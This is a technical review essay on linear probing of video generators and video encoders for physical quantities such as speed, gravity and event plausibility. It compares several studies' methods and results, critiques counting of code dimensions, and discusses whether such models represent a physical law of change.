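A linear probe can read a ball's speed and direction, and the strength of gravity acting on it, from the activations of large video generators. The probe predicts gravity far better from the activations than from the models' input. Probes can also distinguish possible events from impossible ones, though much less reliably on harder tests. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether generators or video encoders do better at this, mostly because they used different tests and probes.

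### Speed, direction and gravity

Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to render 200 clips of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown into the air. In the throws, gravity varies between clips from 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared. This is about a fiftieth of Earth's gravity, so the ball stays in the air for the whole 3.4-second clip. They ran the clips through the image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion).

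The table shows how well a linear probe predicts each quantity when the latent is half noise. The first number in each cell is the $R^2$ from activations in a disk around the object, averaged over ten layers. The number in brackets is the $R^2$ from the model's input in the same disk.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
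| Direction of rolling ball | 0.99 (0.86) | 0.98 (0.65) | 0.89 (0.89) |
| Total momentum in collision | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Angle between the balls' paths before collision | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Gravity in throw | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle of throw | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

At this noise level, most of a rolling ball's speed can already be read from the input, so the transformer adds little. Gravity is a better test because it shows only in how the ball's speed changes over the clip. Even at 14% noise, the activations score at least 0.40 higher than the input for gravity and launch angle in all three models. So the transformer combines information from different moments into a form that a weighted sum can read.

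Probes on Wan and CogVideoX score highest while the latent is still mostly noise, whereas scores for Open-Sora rise only about halfway through denoising. At half noise, probes on Open-Sora's activations predict direction or momentum no better than probes on its input.

The momentum scores are harder to interpret. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's mass follows from its visible size. A probe could therefore predict momentum from activations that represent only size and velocity. The magnitude of momentum also correlates strongly with kinetic energy (0.85), so a good score for one doesn't show which of the two the model represents, if either.

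Esmati and colleagues ran a smaller test on Kang and colleagues' simulated throws, using versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. A linear probe on the best layer of each model recovered the ball's starting position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for Wan and about 0.99 for the other two. They reported no input baseline for these scores. The first frame shows the starting position and the next few frames show the velocity, so these results are weaker evidence of what the transformer computes than the gravity result is.

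### Where the information is

The disk around the ball contains only 1–2% of the tokens, but probes predict much better from it than from the average over all tokens. For gravity in Wan, $R^2$ is 0.92 from the disk and 0.13 from the whole picture. Dilution explains part of this gap, but decoy disks with as many tokens also scored lower than the real disk, so the information seems to be concentrated at the ball.

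Total momentum is an exception. In CogVideoX, the probe scores 0.90 from the whole picture and 0.76 from the disks around the two balls. The difference in Wan is smaller but in the same direction. Total momentum is a property of the pair, so tokens between or around the balls may also carry information about it. The probe also averages the two disks, which may lose information about which ball is heavier.

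Kneifl and colleagues then tested whether the tokens for a single moment contain information about the whole path by limiting the probe to the disk in one time slot. The probe could predict neither speed nor gravity from the pixels of a single frame. It could partly predict speed from the clean VAE latent but scored only 0.07 to 0.12 for gravity. It scored 0.41 to 0.81 for gravity from the transformer's activations, depending on the model.

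Some of that may come from the ball's height. Under stronger gravity, a ball is usually lower by the middle of the clip, and a token's position in the picture can be read from its activations. Given the simulator's ranges of starting heights, launch speeds and gravity, height alone would account for about a fifth of the variation in gravity halfway through the clip and about half at the end. Height can't fully explain the highest scores, so in the best case the tokens at the ball carry information that the network must have gathered from other moments.

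### Before and after a collision

A world state has to change when the scene changes. The collision clips test this because each ball has one speed before contact and another after it. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes to predict each speed from time slots on either the same side of the collision or the other side. Predictions from the same side were always better. This suggests that the activations represent the ball's current speed and don't only repeat one summary of the clip at every token.

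Slots from before the collision also carry information about the speed after it, and vice versa. Reading the later speed from the earlier slots gave 80% of the same-phase score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Reading the earlier speed from the later slots gave 67%, 51% and 10%, respectively. The two speeds are only weakly correlated (0.22), so a probe can't simply infer one from the other.

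The researchers call the first of these effects "anticipation", but it doesn't show that the models predict the collision's outcome. Each model received a noisy version of the entire clip, including the frames after contact, and attention can carry information from late tokens to early ones. The information about the later speed could therefore have come from the later frames. To test prediction, researchers would have to remove those frames from the input.

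The balls also stay in view in all of these scenes, so the experiments show that a generator's activations can represent the motion of a visible ball, but not that they still represent a ball hidden behind a box.

### New scenes

Kneifl and colleagues checked that their probes didn't rely on details of one scene by applying them to scenes with a checkerboard floor, a soda can instead of the ball, a side view instead of an overhead view, or five colliding balls instead of two.

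With scale and offset adjusted on ten videos from the new scene, the median $R^2$ was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it fell from 0.842 to 0.295, so a good score in one scene doesn't guarantee that the same direction in the activations tracks the quantity in another.

Without the adjustment, the medians were 0.73 for Wan, 0.55 for CogVideoX and −14.36 for Open-Sora. How much the adjustment mattered depended on the change:

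- **More balls:** For both Wan and CogVideoX, a speed probe trained on two balls scored 0.92 on five without any adjustment.
- **A can instead of a ball:** Wan's speed probe scored −2.27 without adjustment and 0.94 with it. It ranked the speeds almost perfectly but gave them the wrong scale or offset.
- **A side view:** Wan's speed probe scored 0.05 without adjustment and only 0.54 with it, so the new viewpoint changed more than the scale.

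Probes trained on the average of all tokens mostly failed to transfer. Their median after adjustment was 0.773 for the can but close to zero for the other changes. A new floor changes most of the picture, so it affects an average over the whole picture much more than an average over the ball.

For Wan and CogVideoX, these results make it unlikely that the probes relied mainly on one floor or one object. But speeds in the changed scenes were chosen the same way as in the originals, so the results don't show whether the same probe works for much faster or slower balls, where Kang and colleagues' small generators failed. Kneifl and colleagues also didn't report transfer scores for the input. Those scores would show how much of the success depends on the transformer.

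### Possible and impossible events

Judging whether an event is possible is harder than predicting speed. On IntPhys, for example, a model has to combine what went behind a screen with what came out. Esmati and colleagues tested whether linear probes could make this judgment from a model's activations on IntPhys and InfLevel. They obtained the activations by reverse sampling, averaged them over all tokens at each layer, and trained a probe on 60% of the examples to classify single clips as possible or impossible.

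On the other 40%, the probes for Wan were right 81.27% of the time when the video was halfway between noise and the clean clip. Probes for the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2, a later V-JEPA model, were right 71.36% of the time. All three generators beat all four versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Probes on the VAE latents scored 50%, no better than guessing.

These figures are averages over all of a model's layers, so a model can rank lower because its early layers are uninformative, even if its best layer is as good as another model's. Wan's best layer reached 88.90%, but that score is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers selected it from 30 layers and many noise levels using the same clips that produced the score.

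The first layers usually did worst. The best were layer 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX. Esmati and colleagues compare these with the intermediate layers where Joseph, Garrido and colleagues found physical information in video encoders (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026). Kneifl and colleagues could read speed and gravity from the first few layers of their generators, with the best scores in the early to middle layers. It makes sense that speed and gravity would be readable earlier if a network has to work out where objects are and how they move before it can compare the beginning of an event with its end. But Esmati's and Kneifl's teams used different models and clips, so their results can't establish the order within any one network.

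Wan had the narrowest layers of the three generators and the highest accuracy. Esmati and colleagues suggest that a narrower network has less room for texture, so the physical signal is less diluted. They call this only suggestive, since it rests on three models that differ in many other ways. LTX, the generator with the widest layers, did best in their IntPhys 2 results, which is another reason for doubt.

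IntPhys 2 was also much harder. All the models, both generators and encoders, scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators no longer had a clear lead. So a probe that works on simple scenes with a screen may fail on realistic scenes with a moving camera.

### Generators and encoders compared

Punzo and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video on IntPhys 2 and their subset of Minimal Video Pairs. They found that it did worse than encoders, which seems to contradict Esmati and colleagues. The table shows the best result for each family of models, as the percentage of scenes in which both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones for IntPhys 2, and the percentage of pairs with both clips classified correctly for Minimal Video Pairs.

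| Test and probe | LTX-Video | Best V-JEPA | Best VideoMAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, linear | 49.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 16.7 |
| IntPhys 2, multilayer | 45.1 | 54.2 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| IntPhys 2, attentive | 48.4 | 66.0 | 73.9 | 16.7 |
| Minimal Video Pairs, linear | 50.2 | 47.9 | 36.0 | 25 |
| Minimal Video Pairs, multilayer | 68.6 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 25 |
| Minimal Video Pairs, attentive | 83.0 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 25 |

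With linear probes, LTX is about level with the best encoders on IntPhys 2 and slightly ahead on Minimal Video Pairs. It falls clearly behind both encoder families only with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, so the two studies' linear-probe results don't contradict each other.

The two studies also agree fairly well on IntPhys 2. When Punzo and colleagues scored single clips, their attentive probe was right 64% of the time for LTX, within the 55–68% range that Esmati and colleagues found with linear probes. But it was right 83% of the time for V-JEPA 2 and 81% for VideoMAE, so the stronger probe seems to have helped these encoders much more than it helped LTX.

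The generators' large lead appeared on IntPhys and InfLevel. More than half of the clips in the Minimal Video Pairs subset come from InfLevel, but most of the rest come from another benchmark, GRASP, and fewer than 4% come from IntPhys. One shouldn't expect the same gap between models on such a different mix of events, even with a linear probe.

The small clips that Punzo and colleagues fed to LTX may have made the attentive probe's task harder. *LTX-Video* (2025) describes a VAE that shrinks each spatial dimension by a factor of 32 and time by a factor of eight. A clip of 16 frames at 224×224 pixels is therefore reduced to 7×7 positions in two or three time slots, or roughly 100 to 150 tokens. The largest VideoMAE model had 1,568 tokens for the same number of frames, and the largest original V-JEPA, which received bigger frames, had 4,608. An attentive probe works by comparing tokens, and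 it had far fewer to compare in LTX.

Esmati and colleagues gave LTX 97 frames of 256×256 pixels, or about 832 tokens, and followed the model's own path by reverse sampling. Punzo and colleagues probed distilled versions of LTX, which generate video in fewer steps, at ten noise levels. Any of these differences could affect the results, and neither study varied them one at a time.

The attentive scores are also harder to attribute to the models, because an attentive probe can itself compare moments in the video. Punzo and colleagues didn't train the same probe on pixels or VAE latents, so it's unclear how much of V-JEPA's 95% comes from the encoder and how much from the probe. A smaller problem with the linear scores is that LTX's result is the best of 40 combinations of layer and noise level, while each encoder's is the best of only four layers.

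Encoders don't always beat generators when the probe is attentive. For *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with four attention layers to reconstruct the shape of real scenes from frozen activations. On videos of single objects, the error was 0.284 for the generator Wan 2.1 and 0.439 for the encoder V-JEPA. On larger scenes, it was 1.051 and 1.576. Open-Sora 2.0 also beat V-JEPA, while the older CogVideoX did worse on most measures. The study tested geometry and camera movement, not physical events, but it shows that an attentive probe can extract a lot from a generator. LTX's poor result may therefore be specific to that model or to how the researchers used it.

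### What the VAE latent contains

Esmati and colleagues report that the VAE latent carries no physical signal. Kneifl and colleagues found that the clean latent contains useful information about speed. Both findings can be true, because the first is about whether a whole event is possible and the second is about how fast an object moves.

Each time slot in Wan's latent covers about four frames, or a sixth of a second. A ball moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in that time, so the code for a single slot can record how far it moved. Gravity of 0.2 metres per second squared shifts the ball by only ½ × 0.2 × (1/6)² metres, or less than 3 millimetres, in the same time. Gravity's effect becomes obvious only over several slots, which fits the low scores of 0.07 to 0.12 for gravity from a single slot of the clean latent.

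A linear probe on the latents can't combine the beginning of a clip with its end, so it should score about 50% on IntPhys even if the latents hold all the facts needed to judge the event.

Averaging also affects a probe's score. With the latent half noise, the probe on Wan's input predicts a rolling ball's speed with an $R^2$ of 0.84 when it reads only the disk around the ball, but only 0.25 when it averages over the whole picture. A probe can therefore score low on the whole latent even when the information is easy to read from part of it.

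### Discarding implausible videos early

If activations during denoising can be used to predict that a video will be implausible, a system could stop generating it and save the remaining computation. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) tested this idea in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* with VideoPhy, a collection of about 4,500 generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. They added noise to the videos, passed them through CogVideoX-2B and trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict the ratings.

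They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen plausible video above a randomly chosen implausible one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best result was 0.638, from layer 10 of 30 at the highest of the three noise levels, compared with 0.537 for the noisy VAE latent.

This signal is much weaker than the one Esmati and colleagues found in the same model on IntPhys and InfLevel. The random noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since Kneifl and colleagues got excellent readings with it. The test material is a more likely reason, because IntPhys has clean scenes with one clear violation, while VideoPhy has messy generated videos and depends on human judgement.

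The probe also relies partly on each generator's style. Activations clustered strongly by which model had made the video. When Tang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on videos from the same generator, the AUC averaged 0.611, but the average fell to 0.538 when they tested it on videos from a different generator. A general physics signal should have transferred better, so the probe may largely detect how a particular generator's bad videos tend to look wrong.

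Tang and colleagues therefore trained a separate verifier for each generator, using only that generator's videos. Each verifier is a small network with one attention layer that rates the physical plausibility of an unfinished video. The verifiers' AUCs were 0.684 for CogVideoX-2B, 0.660 for CogVideoX-5B and 0.657 for Wan 2.1. The first figure is especially uncertain because the researchers had only 343 videos from that model and held out 15% of them, or about 51, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. They also used the held-out videos to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the score.

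They compared the verifier with LikePhys, a method from *Evaluating Intuitive Physics Understanding* (2025) that needs no labelled examples. LikePhys tests whether a generator assigns a higher likelihood to physically possible videos than to impossible ones. It estimates likelihood from the generator's denoising error. Its AUC was 0.554 for CogVideoX-2B, 0.488 for CogVideoX-5B and 0.627 for Wan. Wan's denoising errors were almost as informative as the verifier, which was trained on human ratings.

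Tang and colleagues use the verifier to choose among four videos started from different noise. After 20 of 50 denoising steps, they discard the two with the lowest scores. After 30 steps, they discard one more and finish only the remaining one. This takes 20×4 + 10×2 + 20×1 = 120 passes through the transformer, plus a few for scoring, compared with 200 for finishing all four. On CogVideoX-2B, the time per prompt fell by 37%, from 778 to 490 seconds.

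On PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical phenomena, this early selection scored 0.515, the same as finishing all four videos and letting the verifier choose. Discarding videos at random scored 0.490, so the verifier improved the score by only 0.025, which could partly be chance.

The paper also gives a much lower score for the ordinary model, 0.370, which comes from the benchmark's original paper. It attributes much of the improvement over that score to generating several videos. That can't be right, because choosing at random from four videos should on average be no better than generating one. A more likely explanation is that the two groups generated or scored the videos differently.

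Among the larger models, selection raised the benchmark score from 0.569 to 0.612 on Wan but barely changed it on CogVideoX-5B, from 0.363 to 0.365. Tang and colleagues raised the CogVideoX-5B score to 0.496 by also adjusting the noisy latent during generation to increase the verifier's score. The same adjustment gave no further gain on Wan, where GPT-4o, the language model that compared the videos, rated 157 of 160 pairs as ties.

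## Separate physical variables or a distributed code

A probe can predict a ball's speed from a network's activations without showing how the network stores that speed. A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, keeps a short list of numbers for each object, such as its position, velocity and mass. The game uses the same numbers to draw the object, move it and detect collisions. A network might instead spread the speed over hundreds of activations and encode it separately for each task. The activations that reveal a ball's direction might then play no part in judging whether its path is possible.

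The contrast between separate variables and a distributed code combines two questions: how many dimensions a quantity takes up, and whether different tasks use the same copy of it. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, since a network could spread speed over fifty dimensions and still use those same fifty for every task.

### Physics engines in the head

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people predict everyday events with an "intuitive physics engine". This engine holds a rough 3D model of the objects and advances it in short steps. It repeats the simulation with slightly different starting conditions because people never see a scene exactly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics* describes how the mind first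 "derenders" the image into such a model, the reverse of rendering.

In one experiment, 13 people rated how likely 60 towers of ten blocks were to fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with simulations that shifted the blocks slightly and added small forces, but only at 0.64 with an exact simulation. One delicately balanced tower would have stayed up, but people rated it among the least stable, and it also ranked there in the noisy simulations.

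In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to infants and compared the mind to a game engine, which divides a scene into a few objects with properties. They contrasted this with neural networks that treat the whole scene as one high-dimensional vector and predict the next vector from it. They conceded that people solve some physical problems by qualitative reasoning, without simulating anything.

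The opposing view is that people use many separate rules and shortcuts. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, point to an experiment in which someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum. People are very bad at drawing the path of the falling weight, but much better at placing a bucket to catch it. The physics is identical, so a single physics engine should do equally well at both. Davis and colleagues conclude that people use different mechanisms for different tasks, and that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning.

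Answers alone can't settle this, because someone could find the weight's landing point by simulating its motion or by using a formula and get the same result, as Davis and Marcus (2015) noted in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*. Evidence of reuse can't settle it either. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a shared resource for physical reasoning, but acknowledges that it could consist of general rules instead of a simulator. The same dispute should be easier to resolve for neural networks, since researchers can look inside them much more easily than inside people.

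### Surprise in a video encoder

The case that video encoders have something to explain rests largely on *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, in which Garrido and colleagues scored V-JEPA by its surprise, the error in its prediction of the frames that follow:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \lVert P(E(\text{past frames})) - \bar{E}(\text{next frames})\rVert_1$$

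$E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. In each pair of clips, the researchers counted the clip with the higher average surprise as V-JEPA's choice for the impossible one.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of past frames that worked best for each physical property, but using a fixed number lowered V-JEPA's scores only a little.

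V-JEPA was good at detecting objects that vanished or changed shape. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. Some of these failures have little to do with physics, because V-JEPA's memory covers only a few seconds of video. In InfLevel's solidity and gravity tests, that is too short to include the earlier part of the video that shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom.

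Garrido and colleagues then retrained V-JEPA with less data, smaller networks and different tasks. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still got over 70% of pairs right on every IntPhys property. A network with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. The choice of footage mattered more. Training only on short clips of people handling objects left V-JEPA close to chance.

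So a modest network can learn to detect some impossible events by predicting representations. But the surprise score is a single number for each clip, and either a list of objects or a distributed code could produce it.

### Five predictions

Joseph and colleagues examined the activations of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE V2 model to see whether the models represent physical variables separately or in a distributed code. They derived five predictions from the physics-engine view and rejected all of them.

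| If the encoder worked like a physics engine | What they found |
|---|---|
| It would derive acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is decodable as early as velocity |
| It would store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction are separate and appear at different depths |
| It would use the same motion variables for different tasks | The codes for direction and plausibility are nearly orthogonal |
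| Each variable would need few dimensions | Direction takes up tens of dimensions |
| Each object's motion would have its own place | Direction is decodable from patches all over the frame |

The motion tests used 392 rendered clips of one ball moving at constant speed, with seven starting points for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Another 280 clips showed a ball speeding up.

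The acceleration result is weak because acceleration determines average speed in those 280 clips. The ball always starts from rest and accelerates steadily for two-thirds of a second, so its average speed in metres per second is always a third of its acceleration in metres per second squared. A probe that seems to read acceleration could be reading average speed, so this test can't show whether the encoder skipped velocity.

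### One third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues found that linear probes for telling possible from impossible IntPhys clips jumped from near chance to between 85% and 95% accuracy at about one third of the network's depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. They call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE network showed a similar jump, so the low surprise scores of VideoMAE's second version don't mean that training on pixels always leaves this information out.

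Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from this zone onwards. One likely reason is that each V-JEPA 2 token covers two frames. A faster ball changes more pixels between the two whichever way it rolls, so speed is easy to get from the average over the picture. Getting direction requires working out where the ball came from.

The early layers contain traces of direction, but these depend on where the ball is. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer network, direction becomes decodable from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. The jump is therefore a change from a local code for direction to one that works anywhere in the frame. Joseph and colleagues compare it to the primate visual cortex, where early areas respond to motion in one spot and later areas combine motion over a wider region.

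Encoding velocity in polar coordinates (speed and direction) is only weak evidence against a video generator containing a physics engine. Horizontal and vertical velocity contain the same information, and a program can use either pair.

### Whether plausibility depends on direction

The abilities to read direction and to detect impossible events appear at the same depth, so detecting impossible events might depend on reading direction. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces (sets of dimensions) that the two kinds of probes use. The average angle between the subspaces was about 70° in most layers, and the direction subspace captured 7–13% of the plausibility subspace.

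At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 available dimensions, so it should capture about 13.3% of any random subspace. The measured figure was 12.9%, close to what chance would produce. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't reuse direction in computing plausibility.

Probes for plausibility and direction of motion can be orthogonal even if the network computes plausibility from direction. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen, and nothing there could turn it around. Let $d_1$ be +1 if the ball moves right before the screen and −1 if it moves left, and let $d_2$ be the same for its motion afterwards. The event is possible only when the two match, so plausibility is the product $d_1d_2$. When all four combinations are equally common, this product has zero correlation with $d_1$ and with $d_2$. A network could therefore compute plausibility from the two directions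 and store it in a dimension of its own, which would make its probe orthogonal to theirs.

A stronger test is to damage one ability and see whether the other gets worse. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens, only in the layers of the emergence zone. A patch is 16 pixels wide and a time slot covers two frames. The table shows how well probes could then read direction, detect impossible clips and classify still images from ImageNet.

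| Attention blocked within | Direction ($R^2$) | Impossible clips (% correct) | ImageNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| 1 time slot | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| 3 time slots | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| 3 patches and 1 time slot | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Joseph and colleagues emphasise that both physical abilities need local attention, while image classification hardly does. But some of their settings block more than local attention. A clip has only eight time slots, so blocking attention between slots up to three apart removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings. They also didn't test blocking distant attention instead, so part of the damage could come from losing so much attention of any kind.

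The table also gives better evidence for separate codes than the angles do. With three time slots blocked, direction can still mostly be decoded, but the plausibility probe is close to chance. With three patches and one slot blocked, direction can hardly be decoded, yet the plausibility probe scores only 5.5 points lower than with three patches blocked alone. If the plausibility judgement relied on the direction that these probes read, losing it should have lowered that score more. The main weakness is that the two tests use different videos, and many IntPhys violations, such as a cube turning into a cone, have nothing to do with direction.

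### Forty to fifty features for one angle

Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions that encode direction by training a linear probe, removing the dimensions it used, and training a new probe on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. This is a version of iterative nullspace projection, a method developed to remove unwanted information such as gender from language representations. By this count, direction needed about 40 to 50 features in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility needed about 20.

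*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count depends on the coordinates. A simple version of the argument uses two independent quantities with equal variance, a ball's speed $s$ and the floor's brightness $n$. If a network stores them as $(s, n)$, the best probe for speed reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves only $n$, so the count is one.

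Now suppose that the network stores $(s+n,\ n)$, which contains exactly the same information. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are $(1,-1)$. Removing that direction leaves a multiple of

$$(s+n)+n = s+2n$$

A new probe can still predict speed from this with an $R^2$ of 1/(1+4) = 0.2, so the count is two. The angle between the speed and brightness probes also changes, from 90° in the first version to 45° in the second, which is another reason not to read much into the angles between subspaces.

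This matters for a transformer because each layer first takes mostly weighted sums of its input, so a change in the weights could undo such a recoding. When Jin and colleagues ran a similar procedure on simulated data, it stopped after one removal in all 20 runs with the original coordinates, but made at least two removals in all 20 runs with each of five recodings. Recoding V-JEPA 2's own activations did not change the first probe's predictions, but it changed the results of later rounds.

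A much shorter method can also remove direction. *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear probe can recover a quantity exactly when the activations have zero covariance with it, so it is enough to remove the part of the activations that covaries with the quantity. Joseph and colleagues represented direction by its sine and cosine, so this part has at most two dimensions. On any given set of clips, removing two well-chosen dimensions would therefore be enough, however widely the code is spread across the network. *LEACE* also explains that the iterative method is wasteful because it uses orthogonal projections, which are generally not the best way to erase information.

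The small number of videos probably raises the count further. With about 314 training clips and 1,024 dimensions, many different probes fit the data, so removing one leaves others nearly as good. The count also varies within the study. Direction takes up 136 dimensions at layer 8 in the subspace comparison, but the probe sequence for the steering test stopped after 25 probes with two outputs each, or 50 dimensions.

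### A ring in many dimensions

Other evidence on the shape of the code doesn't depend on counting. Joseph and colleagues found that many neurons in the emergence zone respond most strongly to one direction of motion and gradually less to others, following a cosine curve. Their preferred directions cover the full circle, and together their responses form a ring. The team found no such ring for speed.

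*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes the number of variables needed to describe a pattern of activity (its intrinsic dimension) from the number of dimensions the pattern extends into (its embedding dimension). A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle identifies any point on it, but a twisted ring can extend into any number of dimensions. In mice, the neural activity that encodes head direction forms a twisted ring in far more than one dimension, and the position on the ring gives the angle of the head.

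V-JEPA 2 may therefore have a single variable for direction that takes up dozens of dimensions. Even if Joseph and colleagues' count were reliable, it would be closer to a measure of the embedding dimension than of the number of variables, which is what the physics-engine view is mainly about.

They also tried to change the direction a probe reads. In the layer 8 activations, they changed only the part inside the subspace of the removed probes, solving for values at which those probes would all give a chosen angle. The error was under 0.5° when they changed the activations along all the probe directions and over 80° when they used only one, compared with about 90° for random guessing.

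The first figure is hard to interpret because the method adjusts the activations so that its own probes output the target. A stricter test in an appendix used a new probe trained on separate videos. Before steering, this probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Steering with 20 probes reduced this to 11.9°, while steering with one to five left it above 50°. So the intervention changed something that an independent probe also uses, and it needed many dimensions to do so.

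Steering may have needed many dimensions partly because the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the best one for changing it. In the $(s+n,\ n)$ example, a faster ball raises only the first number, but moving the activations along the probe's weights, $(1,-1)$, also changes the second and therefore the brightness. Moving along the direction in which the activations naturally vary might require fewer dimensions. The closest test Joseph and colleagues report counts against this, since changing only the ring didn't steer the ball's direction of motion effectively. All these results also measure another probe's output, because an encoder produces no video in which the ball could change course.

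### Whether a distributed code can be a state

Joseph and colleagues write in the summary of their conference paper that their findings "argue against compact physics-engine state variables". That is a reasonable conclusion about the layout of a game engine, which keeps a separate record for each object. The findings don't show that the encoder has no state, because information counts as a state if it suffices for prediction, however it is encoded. Ullman and colleagues contrast a game engine with a single vector that a network updates from one moment to the next, and this alternative also has a state and a transition function.

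The form of the code still matters in practice. Jazayeri and Ostojic explain that spreading information over more dimensions makes it easier to read several quantities without interference, but can make it harder to generalise to new situations. If a network has a separate code for every task, a speed encoded correctly for one task may be of no use for the others. The blocked-attention results suggest some such separation in V-JEPA 2, at least between direction and plausibility.

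These results may not apply to video generators, because Joseph and colleagues exclude diffusion models and warn that such models may store physical information differently. At least two of the findings look different in Kneifl and colleagues' generators. Direction was decodable from the first few layers, with no jump a third of the way through, and the tokens at the ball gave much better readings than the whole picture. The second difference makes sense because a generator has to turn each token back into a particular part of the frame, whereas V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate frames.

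Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Joseph and colleagues mostly averaged over all patches, which hides local information in early layers, while Kneifl and colleagues could read the ball's tokens alone. Also, in a clip with only one ball, an encoder can copy the ball's direction to every patch without confusing it with that of another object.

Storing an object's state in the tokens at its location is closer to a game engine's separate records, but each token still has thousands of dimensions, and nobody has shown that a generator uses the same dimensions for different tasks. The most relevant evidence is that a single probe for speed worked on scenes with two balls and scenes with five. This suggests that the code is shared between scenes, but finding out whether it is also shared between tasks would need a different test. For example, researchers could remove the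 ball's direction from a generator's activations and check whether the generator gets worse at distinguishing possible paths from impossible ones in the same clips.

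## Representing a state and representing its law of change

A probe that reads a ball's speed at every frame doesn't show that the generator uses this speed to compute where the ball goes next. The generator could estimate the speed separately for each frame from the surrounding frames and place the ball by some other means, such as matching its path to similar clips. It would then represent the state at every frame without representing the law that connects one state to the next.

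Some definitions of a "world model" don't require a law of change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn activations into a simplified description of the world. It leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet its definition without representing any rule for what happens next.

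### What having the law requires

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give two conditions that do include the law. Let $z_t$ be the model's internal state, $s_t$ the true state, $a_t$ the action and $\hat f$ the learned transition function. For any two sequences of events, with the second marked by a prime,

$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1}, \qquad z_t=z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t=s'_{t'}$$

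The equation on the left requires that advancing the internal state gives the same result as letting the scene change and then encoding it. The condition on the right requires different scenes to have different internal states, so a model cannot pass by storing nothing.

A video generator has no separate $\hat f$ to check, so researchers would have to rely on probe readings. Checking whether the position and velocity read at frame 30 predict those read at frame 31 is almost worthless on a real clip, because accurate readings will follow the law as the filmed ball does, whatever the network computes. The informative test is to change the velocity at one frame and see whether later positions change by the right amount.

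At frame 30, the hidden ball is at 0.50 metres and moving at 0.5 metres per second. If we raise its encoded velocity by 1 metre per second, then half a second later it should be 0.5 metres further along than it would have been. The table also shows what should happen with a brick at 0.8 metres.

| Time after the edit | Original position | Edited, no brick | Edited, with brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
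| 0.2 s | 0.60 m | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.25 m | 0.80 m |
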